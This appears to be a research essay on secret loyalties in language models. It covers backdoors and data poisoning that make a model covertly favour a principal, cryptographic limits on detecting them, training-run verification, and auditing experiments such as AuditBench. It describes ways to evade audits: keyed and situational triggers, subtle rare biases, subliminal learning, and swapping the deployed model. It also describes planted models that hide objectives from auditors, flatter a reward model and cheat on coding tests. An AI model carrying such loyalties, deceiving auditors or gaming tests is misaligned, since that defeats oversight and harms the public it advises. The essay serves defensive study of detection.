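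Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it followed the declared procedure without revealing the data or the weights. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, a system called ZkAudit has the developer commit to the data and weights and prove that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on the hidden data. Grace could ask how many documents praise an opposition leader, and Omar could ask the same about the president.

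Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical. They cite a proof time of less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 100 billion parameters would need up to 2.8 hours per update. Open-1B went through roughly 85,000 updates, judging by its published speed and running time. Proving that many updates for the 100-billion-parameter model could take up to about 27 years.

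No published test of these 2026 systems comes near the scale of frontier models, which have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Banerjee and Aarne expect that keeping complete records at that scale, including the weights, random seeds and data for every update, would create major storage bottlenecks.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that a company track all its training data in a tamper-proof way, audit the finished model, and prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model for another. The author suspects that frontier companies currently do only the audit. If so, the easiest attack may be to replace the deployed model with a loyal one that no auditor has seen, and verifying the training run would not prevent that. This gap is easier to close than the others because a finished model's weights stay fixed, so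 auditors can regularly compare the deployed copy's hash with the approved model's.

Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not be tracking their data by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI systems could speed up the engineering. It is less hopeful about scenarios where superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

### A verified run of a bad recipe

Two of the threats that Xia and colleagues exclude from their system matter for loyalties. One is collusion between the company and its auditor, which rival auditors make less likely. The other is harmful data that the company openly declares, which rival auditors do much less to prevent. A developer could put examples favouring a senator into the official dataset, train on exactly that dataset, and pass every replay.

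Opponents might find such examples by reading the data, if the examples were crude. But a model can also pick up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait, which is called subliminal learning. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects an attack of this type. The effect seems to depend on the two models sharing a base model, which makes records of where synthetic data came from more valuable. Replay lets an auditor be certain which data the model saw, but the auditor may still not know what the model learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues seem to overstate when they say that replay lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present.

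Goldwasser and colleagues identify a more general limit. Verification suits a client who knows what training it wants and only needs someone else's computers to carry it out, but it works much less well when the provider also supplies the expertise, because the provider then chooses the procedure that the verifier checks. AI companies decide for themselves which data to use, what behaviour to reward and when to stop training, and their rivals have no agreed example of an honest procedure to compare these decisions with. Replaying the training would confirm that the company followed its declared procedure, but the auditors would still have to judge whether that procedure was designed to implant a loyalty.

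A government agency that fine-tuned an existing model for its own use would be in a better position. It could choose the data and settings itself, have both parties approve them, and hire a company only to do the computing. ReplayAudit fits this arrangement well, but it would verify only the fine-tuning, so the agency would still have to trust how the original model was made.

The developer may also refuse to let rivals in. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that commercial concerns may make companies reluctant to reveal training records, and that encrypting the weights doesn't solve this, because verifiers would have to decrypt them to run the check. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the company give the verifier only hashes of its data and snapshots, then load the originals onto a computer cluster with no outside connection and no permanent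 storage. The cluster would run the verifier's tests without revealing the originals.

That arrangement weakens the company's excuse, but it can't force the company to agree. Some caution about rival auditors is reasonable anyway, because if both camps must approve the training data, each can delay a release or press for examples that suit it. They may also compromise on data that makes the model favour them both over everyone else. If they only generated the seed, witnessed the records and replayed the steps, they would have less influence over what the model learns, and the developer would still choose the recipe.

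### What people and logs can reveal

Leaked documents led to the withdrawal of Dual_EC_DRBG after mathematical analysis alone had failed to, and similar evidence could expose a loyal model. To implant a loyalty, somebody has to write or generate the examples, start the training job and get the result approved for release. An engineer may remember being told to add a dataset without the usual review, or a log may list a job that is missing from the official history. Such evidence can expose a scheme even if *d*, the chance that a hard search of the finished model succeeds, is zero, because nobody needs to find the trigger or the key.

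Banerjee and Aarne want deployment logs to state who approved a model, how it was tested and how it was supposed to behave. They also count insiders among the main threats, since employees have legitimate access to the training systems. A log that one of those employees can edit is therefore poor evidence. Rival auditors could each keep a copy of the log's hash from every day of the run. Anyone who later rewrote an entry would have to persuade both camps to replace their copies. The copies would also help to check accusations, which matters because an employee with a grudge could falsely claim that a model has a hidden loyalty, and the opposing party could be eager to believe it.

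Some security measures make this kind of evidence scarcer. Banerjee and Aarne recommend separating the teams that build different data filters, to keep insiders from understanding the whole pipeline and crafting poisoned data that gets through it. They acknowledge that this concentrates power among the few researchers who still understand all of it. Fewer employees could also recognise that something was wrong, and those few researchers may be close to the executive whom the auditors have most reason to suspect.

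If AI systems did most of the development, few engineers could tell investigators what happened. Investigators would then depend more on the logs, which AI systems might also be keeping.

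## Whether the proofs cover loyalties in language models

Overseeing a model's development matters most if nobody can find a loyalty by inspecting the finished model. The proofs that inspection can fail mostly concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A loyalty that worries a government is more likely to be in a language model that writes briefings and gives advice. The proofs may not apply to such models.

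Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires a company to build a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a backdoor key, which lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves the loan. It could sell such changes to applicants. In the version designed for black-box access, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which the tampered model and the original disagree.

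A model secretly loyal to a senator has to help her even when a staff member, who has no key, asks for an ordinary briefing. The model also has to write something useful to her, which takes more than changing a no to a yes. Cryptographers have since proved a similar result for models that write text. The staff member's lack of a key is a more basic problem, because it limits which loyalties any proof of this type can cover.

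### What sets a loyalty off

Loyalties can be sorted into three kinds by what triggers them. A keyed loyalty acts only when the model's input contains a secret key, so someone working for the principal has to get the key into that input. A situational loyalty acts when the model detects certain circumstances, such as a disputed election in which the principal is a candidate. A constant loyalty acts all the time, perhaps by tilting every relevant answer slightly in the principal's favour.

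Keyed and situational loyalties are both narrow. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained had situational loyalties. A broad loyalty may be constant, but a capable model could also wait to act on it until doing so seemed safe. To a tester this would look like a situational loyalty, although the model, not the attacker, would have chosen the situation.

### Only a secret key keeps testers out

The black-box guarantee is that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. With a situational loyalty, a user can find such an input by accident, just by mentioning a disputed election, and a tester can type the same thing. The guarantee therefore can't hold for a situational loyalty, or for a constant one, where such inputs are even easier to find.

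This follows from the definition of undetectability, which has to hold against every efficient algorithm, including one that happens to contain the right guess. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a backdoor that opens for anyone who can solve a fixed puzzle. However hard the puzzle is, some trivial algorithm has the solution written into it. Similarly, an algorithm that asks the model about a disputed election would detect a loyalty triggered by disputed elections.

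A random key avoids this problem because the attacker draws a new one from an enormous number of possibilities. A single guess at a 256-bit key has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right, and no algorithm written before the key is drawn can do noticeably better.

The auditor may not have the algorithm that contains the right guess. Until somebody thinks of the disputed election, the loyalty can go unnoticed even though no proof protects it. But the obstacle is then the auditor's imagination, budget or method, which can all improve, whereas more guessing does not help to find a keyed loyalty.

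But the need for a key also creates a risk that the loyalty will be discovered. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the inputs that set off an undetectable backdoor must have "vanishing density" in ordinary data, so a keyed loyalty will practically never act by chance. The principal has to deliver the key every time, and each delivery may leave a copy in the records of whoever runs the model. An auditor who found one of those inputs could run it again, remove parts of it, and watch the answer change. The guarantee of undetectability covers only a search by someone who has never seen the key in use. Auditors who can read a deployed model's past inputs therefore have a chance that auditors who only test the model do not.

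### How many answers a tester needs

If a loyalty acts in a fraction *p* of ordinary conversations and a tester samples *n* of them, the chance that it acts in at least one sampled conversation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a loyalty that acts in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, 30,000 samples give a chance of about 95%. Reaching 95% generally takes about 3/*p* samples, so a loyalty that acts in one conversation in a million would require about three million.

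The tester also has to recognise the loyal act. A single response is enough if the model urges a user to sabotage a polling station, but not if it writes a slightly warmer briefing about the principal than it otherwise would have. In that case, the tester has to compare how often a suspect model and a clean one favour the principal.

For instance, suppose a clean model recommends the senator's bill in 50% of the cases where either answer would be reasonable, and the loyal model recommends it in 51%. The number of answers needed from each model is roughly

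*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of clean models, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt of this size. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the tilt, so about 1,600 from each model would be enough if the loyal model recommended the bill 55% of the time.

For a loyalty of this kind, the chance that a hard search succeeds (*d*) depends heavily on how much the auditor is willing to spend. An auditor who stopped after 500 answers from each model would flag the 51% model only 6% of the time, barely more often than a clean one. A hostile auditor who paid for 39,000 answers from each would usually catch it.

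A real audit would probably need more answers than this, because an auditor may have to check many principals. If there are 1,000 candidates and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean model will produce about 50 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all the tests to 5% raises the requirement to about 120,000 answers from each model for each principal, or 120 million from each model in total.

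No human could read so many answers, so an AI would have to grade them, and it would make errors. If it mislabels a tenth of them at random, the number of answers needed rises from 39,000 to about 61,000. That error rate is realistic, since the AI judge that Lamerton and Roger used disagreed with human labels on 5 of 50 conversations.

An auditor may not have a clean model for comparison, either. Comparing the suspect model's answers about two similar senators can still reveal favouritism, but that favouritism may only reflect their press coverage.

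A loyalty that is both rare and subtle is much harder to catch. Suppose it changes one recommendation in 10,000, and no single answer looks odd. The tester would need about 390 million answers from each model. A model that handled 100 million such requests a year would change 10,000 recommendations. The principal's benefit shrinks in proportion to the share of recommendations changed, but the number of answers the tester needs grows with the inverse square of that share. A principal with a widely used model can therefore gain a good deal from a loyalty that few auditors could afford to measure. No cryptographic proof guarantees that this loyalty will stay hidden, but it may still go undetected in practice.

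### Situations that the test set leaves out

Suppose a disputed election sets off the loyalty. If auditors draw their test conversations from last year's records and no election was disputed last year, *p* is zero in those records, and drawing more samples from them will not help detect the loyalty.

But auditors can ask a model about a disputed election before one happens. They can write conversations about contested results, impeachments, coups and wars, because a politician would most want a loyal model in these situations. No similar method helps auditors find a random key, because the key has no connection to what the principal wants.

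More specific situations are harder to guess, and a sufficiently specific one is nearly as hard to guess as a key. Twenty types of crisis, 50 countries and 1,000 possible principals make a million combinations, and an AI system could write and run a few conversations for each. If the loyalty also depends on three details, such as the user's job, each with 20 possible values, the number of combinations rises to eight billion.

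A loyalty that depends on a particular kind of crisis is also less useful to the principal, who has to wait for one, whereas a key holder can activate the model at any time. Adding conditions makes the loyalty harder to find but less likely ever to act. If an attacker wants the model to help in most disputed elections, a tester who describes a typical one may trigger the loyalty.

Auditors who correctly guess the situation may still miss the loyalty. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, auditors using fixed sets of prompts found nothing even when they knew the situation. A more capable model might also recognise an invented crisis as a test and behave well until a real one arrived.

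*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that white-box access could help with such a model. A model that decides not to act has still considered the principal, the opportunity and the risk, and this may leave traces in its internal activity or in the probabilities it gives to actions it doesn't take. With a keyed loyalty, the traces may appear only when the key is present. This is an untested research proposal, but it might work on situational and constant loyalties, which the proofs don't cover.

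### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Goldwasser and colleagues' auditor has to judge a model without having seen any suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. They define it as a game between an attacker and a defender who can examine the whole model:

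1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function, which answers yes or no to each input, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

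If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on how flexible the functions are. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the functions in a class can give every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. A neural network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so with a billion weights ε would have to be well below one in a billion. A loyalty that acted in 1 of 10,000 conversations would be much too common for this defence, but a tester could encounter it by sampling conversations.

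With realistic computing power, an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples but, under certain cryptographic assumptions, not for the class of all programs of manageable size. Transformers, the standard design for language models, can compute a wide variety of functions, but the proof that no efficient defence exists relies on specially constructed programs that ordinary training may never produce. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether a defender could recognise triggers in a language model trained in the usual way.

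The defence also requires a random trigger. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions would be interchangeable. For example, one function might favour the senator in disputed elections and the other might treat her neutrally, but there would be no mathematical basis for identifying the neutral one as the original. An attacker who picks disputed elections has chosen the trigger, so the theorems that help defenders don't cover situational loyalties any better than the theorems that help attackers.

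### A proof for language models

The result by Kalavasis and colleagues comes closest to a proof about loyal language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program very hard to understand without changing what it does. More precisely, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated copy came from.

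The proofs rest on three assumptions: that this kind of obfuscation exists, that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, and that some function can hide a message in a prompt and recover it afterwards. Cryptographers have derived the first from other assumptions they consider well founded. Under these assumptions, a developer could deliver a language model that behaves like an honest model on ordinary prompts and like a second model of the developer's choosing on prompts that carry the key. No efficient algorithm could tell the delivered model from an obfuscated honest one, even with access to all the weights.

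The second model can be any language model, including one that plans freely for its principal. The theorem therefore covers keyed loyalties, however sophisticated the model's behaviour is once it receives the key. It doesn't extend to situational loyalties. Obfuscation roughly reduces white-box access to black-box access, so it might stop an auditor from finding in the weights that a disputed election is the trigger, but the auditor could still describe a disputed election to the model and see what it does.

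The theorem's main weakness is that even its honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes this criticism and adds that the whole approach is far from practical. An auditor who expected an ordinary transformer and received one of these models should be able to see that it was unusual. The auditor could not feasibly prove that it contained a backdoor, but could refuse to certify any obfuscated model, much as cryptographers can reject a random-number generator whose constants nobody has explained.

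Kalavasis and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that honest companies have reasons to obfuscate their models. Obfuscation would protect trade secrets and private training data, and it would let customers run a model on their own computers without learning how it works. This could become a serious argument if obfuscation took few resources. But Kalavasis and colleagues also say that companies currently protect their leading language models by withholding the weights and offering only black-box access. A rule against obfuscated models would therefore be a very small burden on an honest company.

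The third assumption has a gap that matters for an audit. The formal definition requires only that the hidden message can be recovered from the altered prompt, not that the prompt reads naturally. The theorem therefore hides the backdoor in the model but doesn't guarantee that the key is hidden in the text. For language models, the theorem also leaves open whether someone who sees one keyed prompt could produce others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave that question to future work and describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

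### A key that adds little

A hidden backdoor gives the principal no special power if other people can do the same things without the key. Even without a backdoor, many classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model err. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor's strength as the ratio of what the key holder can achieve to what the best efficient attacker can achieve without the key. A strength above one means that the key is an advantage.

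One of the white-box backdoors from 2022 has a strength below one. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, say that an attacker without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proof of undetectability still holds, so an auditor still couldn't tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. But a bank that used the model would already be exposed to anyone with the right skills, not just the company with the key.

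Something similar may be true of language models. Kalavasis and colleagues mention research in which slight changes to prompts got past the safeguards of popular models. A principal who can give a model text may therefore be able to manipulate it without planting anything. A keyed loyalty would still be worth having if it were more reliable, or if it kept the principal's rivals from using the same weakness. The original proofs don't establish either advantage, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't analyse what attackers without the key could do.

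Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor gives the holder of its key an advantage. The key holder can take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, and under standard assumptions nobody else can feasibly find such a pair. In small experiments on a single layer, the key worked hundreds of millions of times better than the best other method they tried.

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that their backdoor can be statistically undetectable, which means that no algorithm can reliably detect it, however much computing power it has. However, the experiments used settings more extreme than that proof allows. With such a strong key, an algorithm with unlimited computing power could tell the tampered layer from an untampered one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient algorithms still could not, but they haven't proved it. Making a model treat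 two inputs alike also falls far short of making it favour a senator.

### What nobody has proved about ordinary transformers

The white-box proofs that do not use obfuscation apply only to networks that differ from language models in important ways. Goldwasser and colleagues' results cover networks with a single hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers but impose conditions on them. The first layer must compress its input and keep its random starting values, whereas developers normally train a language model's first layer along with the rest. The later layers must never map clearly different internal states to nearly identical ones, and standard transformers break this condition because their normalisation steps can erase differences of scale.

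The design is also hard to apply to text because its key changes every number in the input by a small amount. In an image, this appears as faint speckling. Text has no equivalent, since replacing every word in a sentence with a slightly different one would usually produce nonsense.

The proofs also concern what happens as networks grow, so they may guarantee little at a particular size. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 pixel values to 256. Their theorem caps any algorithm's ability to detect the tampering at roughly √(256/784), or 0.57, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. This estimate leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and they haven't calculated the exact figure, but a limit of that size would still allow a detector to do much better than guessing.

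Recent work has moved closer to models that people use. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) conjecture that they can hide undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that they can, although the clean model in their comparison is a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights.

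For transformers that produce language, Eggen and colleagues cite work by Draguns and others on backdoors that no efficient tester can set off, even with access to the weights. These backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might see that someone had added an unusual mechanism without being able to find out what it did. Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box backdoor needs a mechanism that checks each input for the key, and Eggen and colleagues consider this mechanism easy to discover in the weights. An auditor who could inspect the weights would be much more likely to detect a keyed loyalty of either type than one who could only query the model.

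The proofs also have little bearing on loyalties that a model learns from data, although Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned data as the main way to implant one. In the proofs, the attacker either tampers with random numbers or alters the finished model directly. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would usually be detectable, because existing methods could already pick up the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave inside a model. But a new form of poisoning might avoid those methods. Nobody has proved that poisoned data can give an ordinary language model an undetectable loyalty, or that an efficient auditor can always find a loyalty implanted this way.

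A proof of undetectability for ordinary transformers would first need a description of honest ones. This is easy for the networks that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, because the honest first layer consists of random numbers from a known distribution. But a pre-trained model, as Choudhary and colleagues point out, has no standard distribution of clean weights for comparison. A frontier language model comes from one very expensive training run, and nobody can say which other weights an honest run might have produced. Auditors who examine the weights for tampering have the same difficulty, since they may not know whether an unusual pattern is evidence of a loyalty or a normal result of training.

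## What auditors have found in experiments, and what made the difference

Where no proof applies, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the researchers know the objective, they can measure how often a serious search succeeds. This rate is the *d* in *m* × *d*.

### Three teams out of four

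In the Anthropic exercise mentioned earlier, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the planted objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the separate AI system that rates a chatbot's answers during training. It was not a loyalty to anyone. The researchers made up 52 quirks in what such systems reward, and the model catered to them even when this made its answers worse. For instance, it would add chocolate to a sushi recipe and, if asked why, say something vague about depth of flavour.

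Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing any of this. They first explored it freely, and then the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams gave the right cause and listed the quirks. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its training data, failed.

The teams catalogued the model's strange answers and asked it to rate its own character (it rated its sycophancy 8.5 out of 10). They also wrote the opening words of its answers as if they were private notes, and the model sometimes continued with a note that it should avoid mentioning reward models. These methods produced clues, but the breakthrough came from the training data, where a very small set of documents described the quirks. A team that found those documents could read the whole list of quirks, or ask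 the model to write out everything it could about the subject.

In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns that people can often interpret. The researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI that might have concerning behaviours, then looked through the active patterns until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same sentence as the query, worked just as well, so access to the data was enough for this step.

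The autoencoder was more useful than searching the data for explaining a particular answer. When Anthropic searched the data using a recipe with misplaced chocolate, it found only other recipes. The autoencoder showed that patterns about reward-model quirks were active while the model wrote the recipe. Anthropic switched those patterns on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

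Three of the four teams found the objective, but it was probably easier to find than a loyalty would be. The model behaved oddly in ordinary conversations, the auditors knew that something was wrong with it, and the organisers gave them an example partway through. The training data also explained the objective in plain words. Anthropic warns that real training data may contain no such explanation, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams. The fourth team had neither the data nor the weights, so the game can't show which of them it needed to succeed. The way the other teams found the objective suggests that it needed the data more.

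### An automated investigator and 56 models

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI investigator to examine 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, which it rarely admitted when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in almost every answer, while others appeared only with certain subjects or users. One model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally.

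The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They taught it to the model through either documents that described the model as having it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. It could always chat with the model it was examining, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if an AI judge decided that any guess matched. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, including chat alone, and ran each set 16 times on every model, for about 11,600 runs in all.

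A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it elsewhere, and three of the tools exploit this. The investigator can have the model continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer the investigator has begun. Another tool supplies reports from Petri, an open-source program in which one AI system holds long conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded across all 56 models.

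| What the investigator had | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus large batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus large batches in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus large batches of answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of the same three techniques without the batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri | 30.9% |
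| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sending prompts in batches made the difference. A helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers. When the investigator had to apply the same techniques by hand, it often skipped them. It never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across the tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On the latter group, nine of the twelve extra tools made the investigator less successful than chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.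 On models that had learned from documents, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs when it used batches of plain text.

This may help explain why three of Anthropic's teams did so well, since their model had also learned about the quirks from documents. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best reflects how hard future frontier models will be to audit.

### Why better access sometimes made things worse

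Tools for seeing inside a model helped auditors with some models and hindered them with others. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that read or altered internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

The investigator often failed because it couldn't interpret what it saw. One of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was close to the right subject, but the investigator followed up with generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

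Other tools misled the investigator. Models altered by the honesty tool often reported faults they didn't have. Investigators who read Petri's reports questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model a chance to commit sabotage, so they fit few of the 14 behaviours.

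These results depend as much on the investigator as on the tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and 25,000 tokens is a small budget for an audit that matters to a government. An investigator built on a current model might use the same evidence much better, so the success rates shouldn't be taken as an upper limit.

In another respect, though, the scoring was generous, because a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. An auditor who named ten possible principals, one of them correct, would be accusing nine innocent people. Every target model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would have accused a model without one.

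The planted models may also have been easier to catch than a model with a real implanted loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces inside a model. They also found an error in their training data that made some models write the user's next message after finishing their answer. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against confession. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. A real attacker could make a similar mistake, and an auditor might then notice its effects before finding the loyalty.

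### Russia, Anthropic and AI laws

Sheshadri and colleagues describe only one of the 14 models, the one that favoured Russia, as having a secret loyalty. They list this loyalty among the behaviours that chat alone often failed to bring out. The difficulty was thinking of Russia, because the loyalty had no password and did not depend on a rare crisis. An auditor who suspected Russia could have asked about sanctions or a border dispute and compared the answers with another model's.

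The researchers also used this loyalty, along with five other behaviours, to develop and adjust their tools. The tools may therefore work better on it than on a loyalty the researchers had never seen.

The model that praised Anthropic's researchers is in some ways closer to a model with a narrow loyalty. It acted normally until a user appeared to come from one company, though it's unclear how flattering the company's researchers would help the company. The investigator rarely found the behaviour through chat alone, and none of the tools for examining the model's internal activity helped. With batches of invented user messages, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

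The method worked because the model, when it had to write the user's part, produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and so didn't have to guess what triggered the behaviour, which is the main obstacle to finding a situational loyalty. But both versions had the weaker training against confession.

A tool can also help just by suggesting a subject to ask about. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In the version taught through documents, with the weaker training against confession, the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It found the bias in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder, which showed patterns about AI governance and regulation. A second model, trained to describe internal activity in words, raised the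 number to 14, and two of the batch tools raised it to 15. Once the investigator knew which subject to ask about, it could bring out the bias with ordinary questions.

### Telling the auditors more

Lamerton and Roger tested how much a hint helps. Their models were loyal to a politician and had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models acted on this loyalty in about 70% of test conversations where the user held the extreme views that triggered it, but in at most 1 in 100 conversations where the user wanted to help a different politician.

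The audits used five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows which situation activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves.
4. The auditor knows whom it serves, but not which situation activates it.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level, Lamerton and Roger applied five fixed tests that needed only black-box access. One was to ask the model directly about its loyalty, and the others resembled the techniques in AuditBench. Each test had ten prewritten prompts, and they sampled three answers to each prompt, for a total of 150 answers per model at each level.

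At the first three levels, no answer from any model revealed the loyalty. At the fourth, the success rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the test. The 17% was only 5 answers out of 30, all from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Across all five tests together, 3% to 6% of answers revealed the loyalty. Even at the fifth level, where the auditors only had to confirm what they already knew, the figure was 5% to 17%.

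Including the politician's name in the prompt helped, but including the situation didn't. Part of the reason may be how Lamerton and Roger scored confessions. A confession counted only if it named the politician, described the situation and described what the model would do. If the prompt already contained the name, the model had one less detail to provide on its own.

They also used Petri, which can adapt its questions during a conversation, and ran 20 conversations with each model at each level. Up to the fourth level, its scores for the loyal models were close to those for clean ones. At the fifth, Petri had the information it needed to play a frustrated supporter of the correct politician who was willing to take extreme action, and the three loyal models acted on the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations. An auditor who had only the politician or only the kind of supporter had to guess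 the other, and both had to be right in the same conversation.

Some of these failures may be due more to the models than to the auditors, because the loyalty worked less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. Lamerton and Roger trained three other models on a smaller proportion of poisoned data, and these acted on the loyalty in only 3 of 60 conversations at the fifth level. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable. A more reliable loyalty would be more dangerous, but an auditor who reached a situation that triggers it would also be more likely to see it.

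The fixed tests also found nothing at the first three levels in a version of one model with a less precise loyalty. This version acted for the wrong politician in as many as 19% of test conversations, mostly for politicians who resembled the principal.

### Clean models that look loyal

At the fifth level, some of the clean models looked loyal too. The smallest clean model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's conversations, while the loyal model of the same size did so in 40%. An auditor judging the two models on those conversations alone would have picked the clean one as loyal. This is probably because a small model is easy to push into helping with almost anything, so it helped Petri's angry supporter without being loyal.

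Confessions can also mislead, because models under pressure often invent hidden objectives. In the fixed tests, an AI judge marked 106 answers as revealing the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked these by hand and found that only 71 matched the loyalty they had planted. None of the 71 came from a clean model. An auditor in a real case would have no description of the true loyalty, and would need another way to decide which confessions to believe.

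One solution is to repeat the conversations with a different politician's name. A model that will help any extremist should respond similarly whichever politician the user supports, while a loyal one should respond more strongly when the user supports its principal. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model at the fifth level, replacing the principal with each of four other politicians. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. In the fixed tests, 18% of answers revealed loyalty to him, compared with 4% to 8% for the others.

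Each of those percentages comes from only 50 answers, and the margins of error overlap, so a real accusation would need a much larger test. The cruder model also tended to help similar politicians, which suggests that a close ally of the principal would be a poor substitute, because the model might favour both. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the Petri comparison at the fourth level without telling Petri the situation, the real principal no longer stood out, because the model acted on its loyalty too rarely.

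This method therefore works well for confirming a suspicion, but is inefficient when auditors don't have one. Lamerton and Roger consider it impractical to run a brute-force search over even a moderately broad range of principals and situations, and suggest starting with the most likely candidates.

### Screening the training data

The same loyalty was much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Its instructions didn't mention loyalties, politicians or violence.

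| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

A smaller share of alarms were correct when poisoned conversations made up less of the data, because there were fewer of them to find while the number of false alarms stayed at two per sample. The samples probably contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the screening gave its top rating to roughly four in ten of them.

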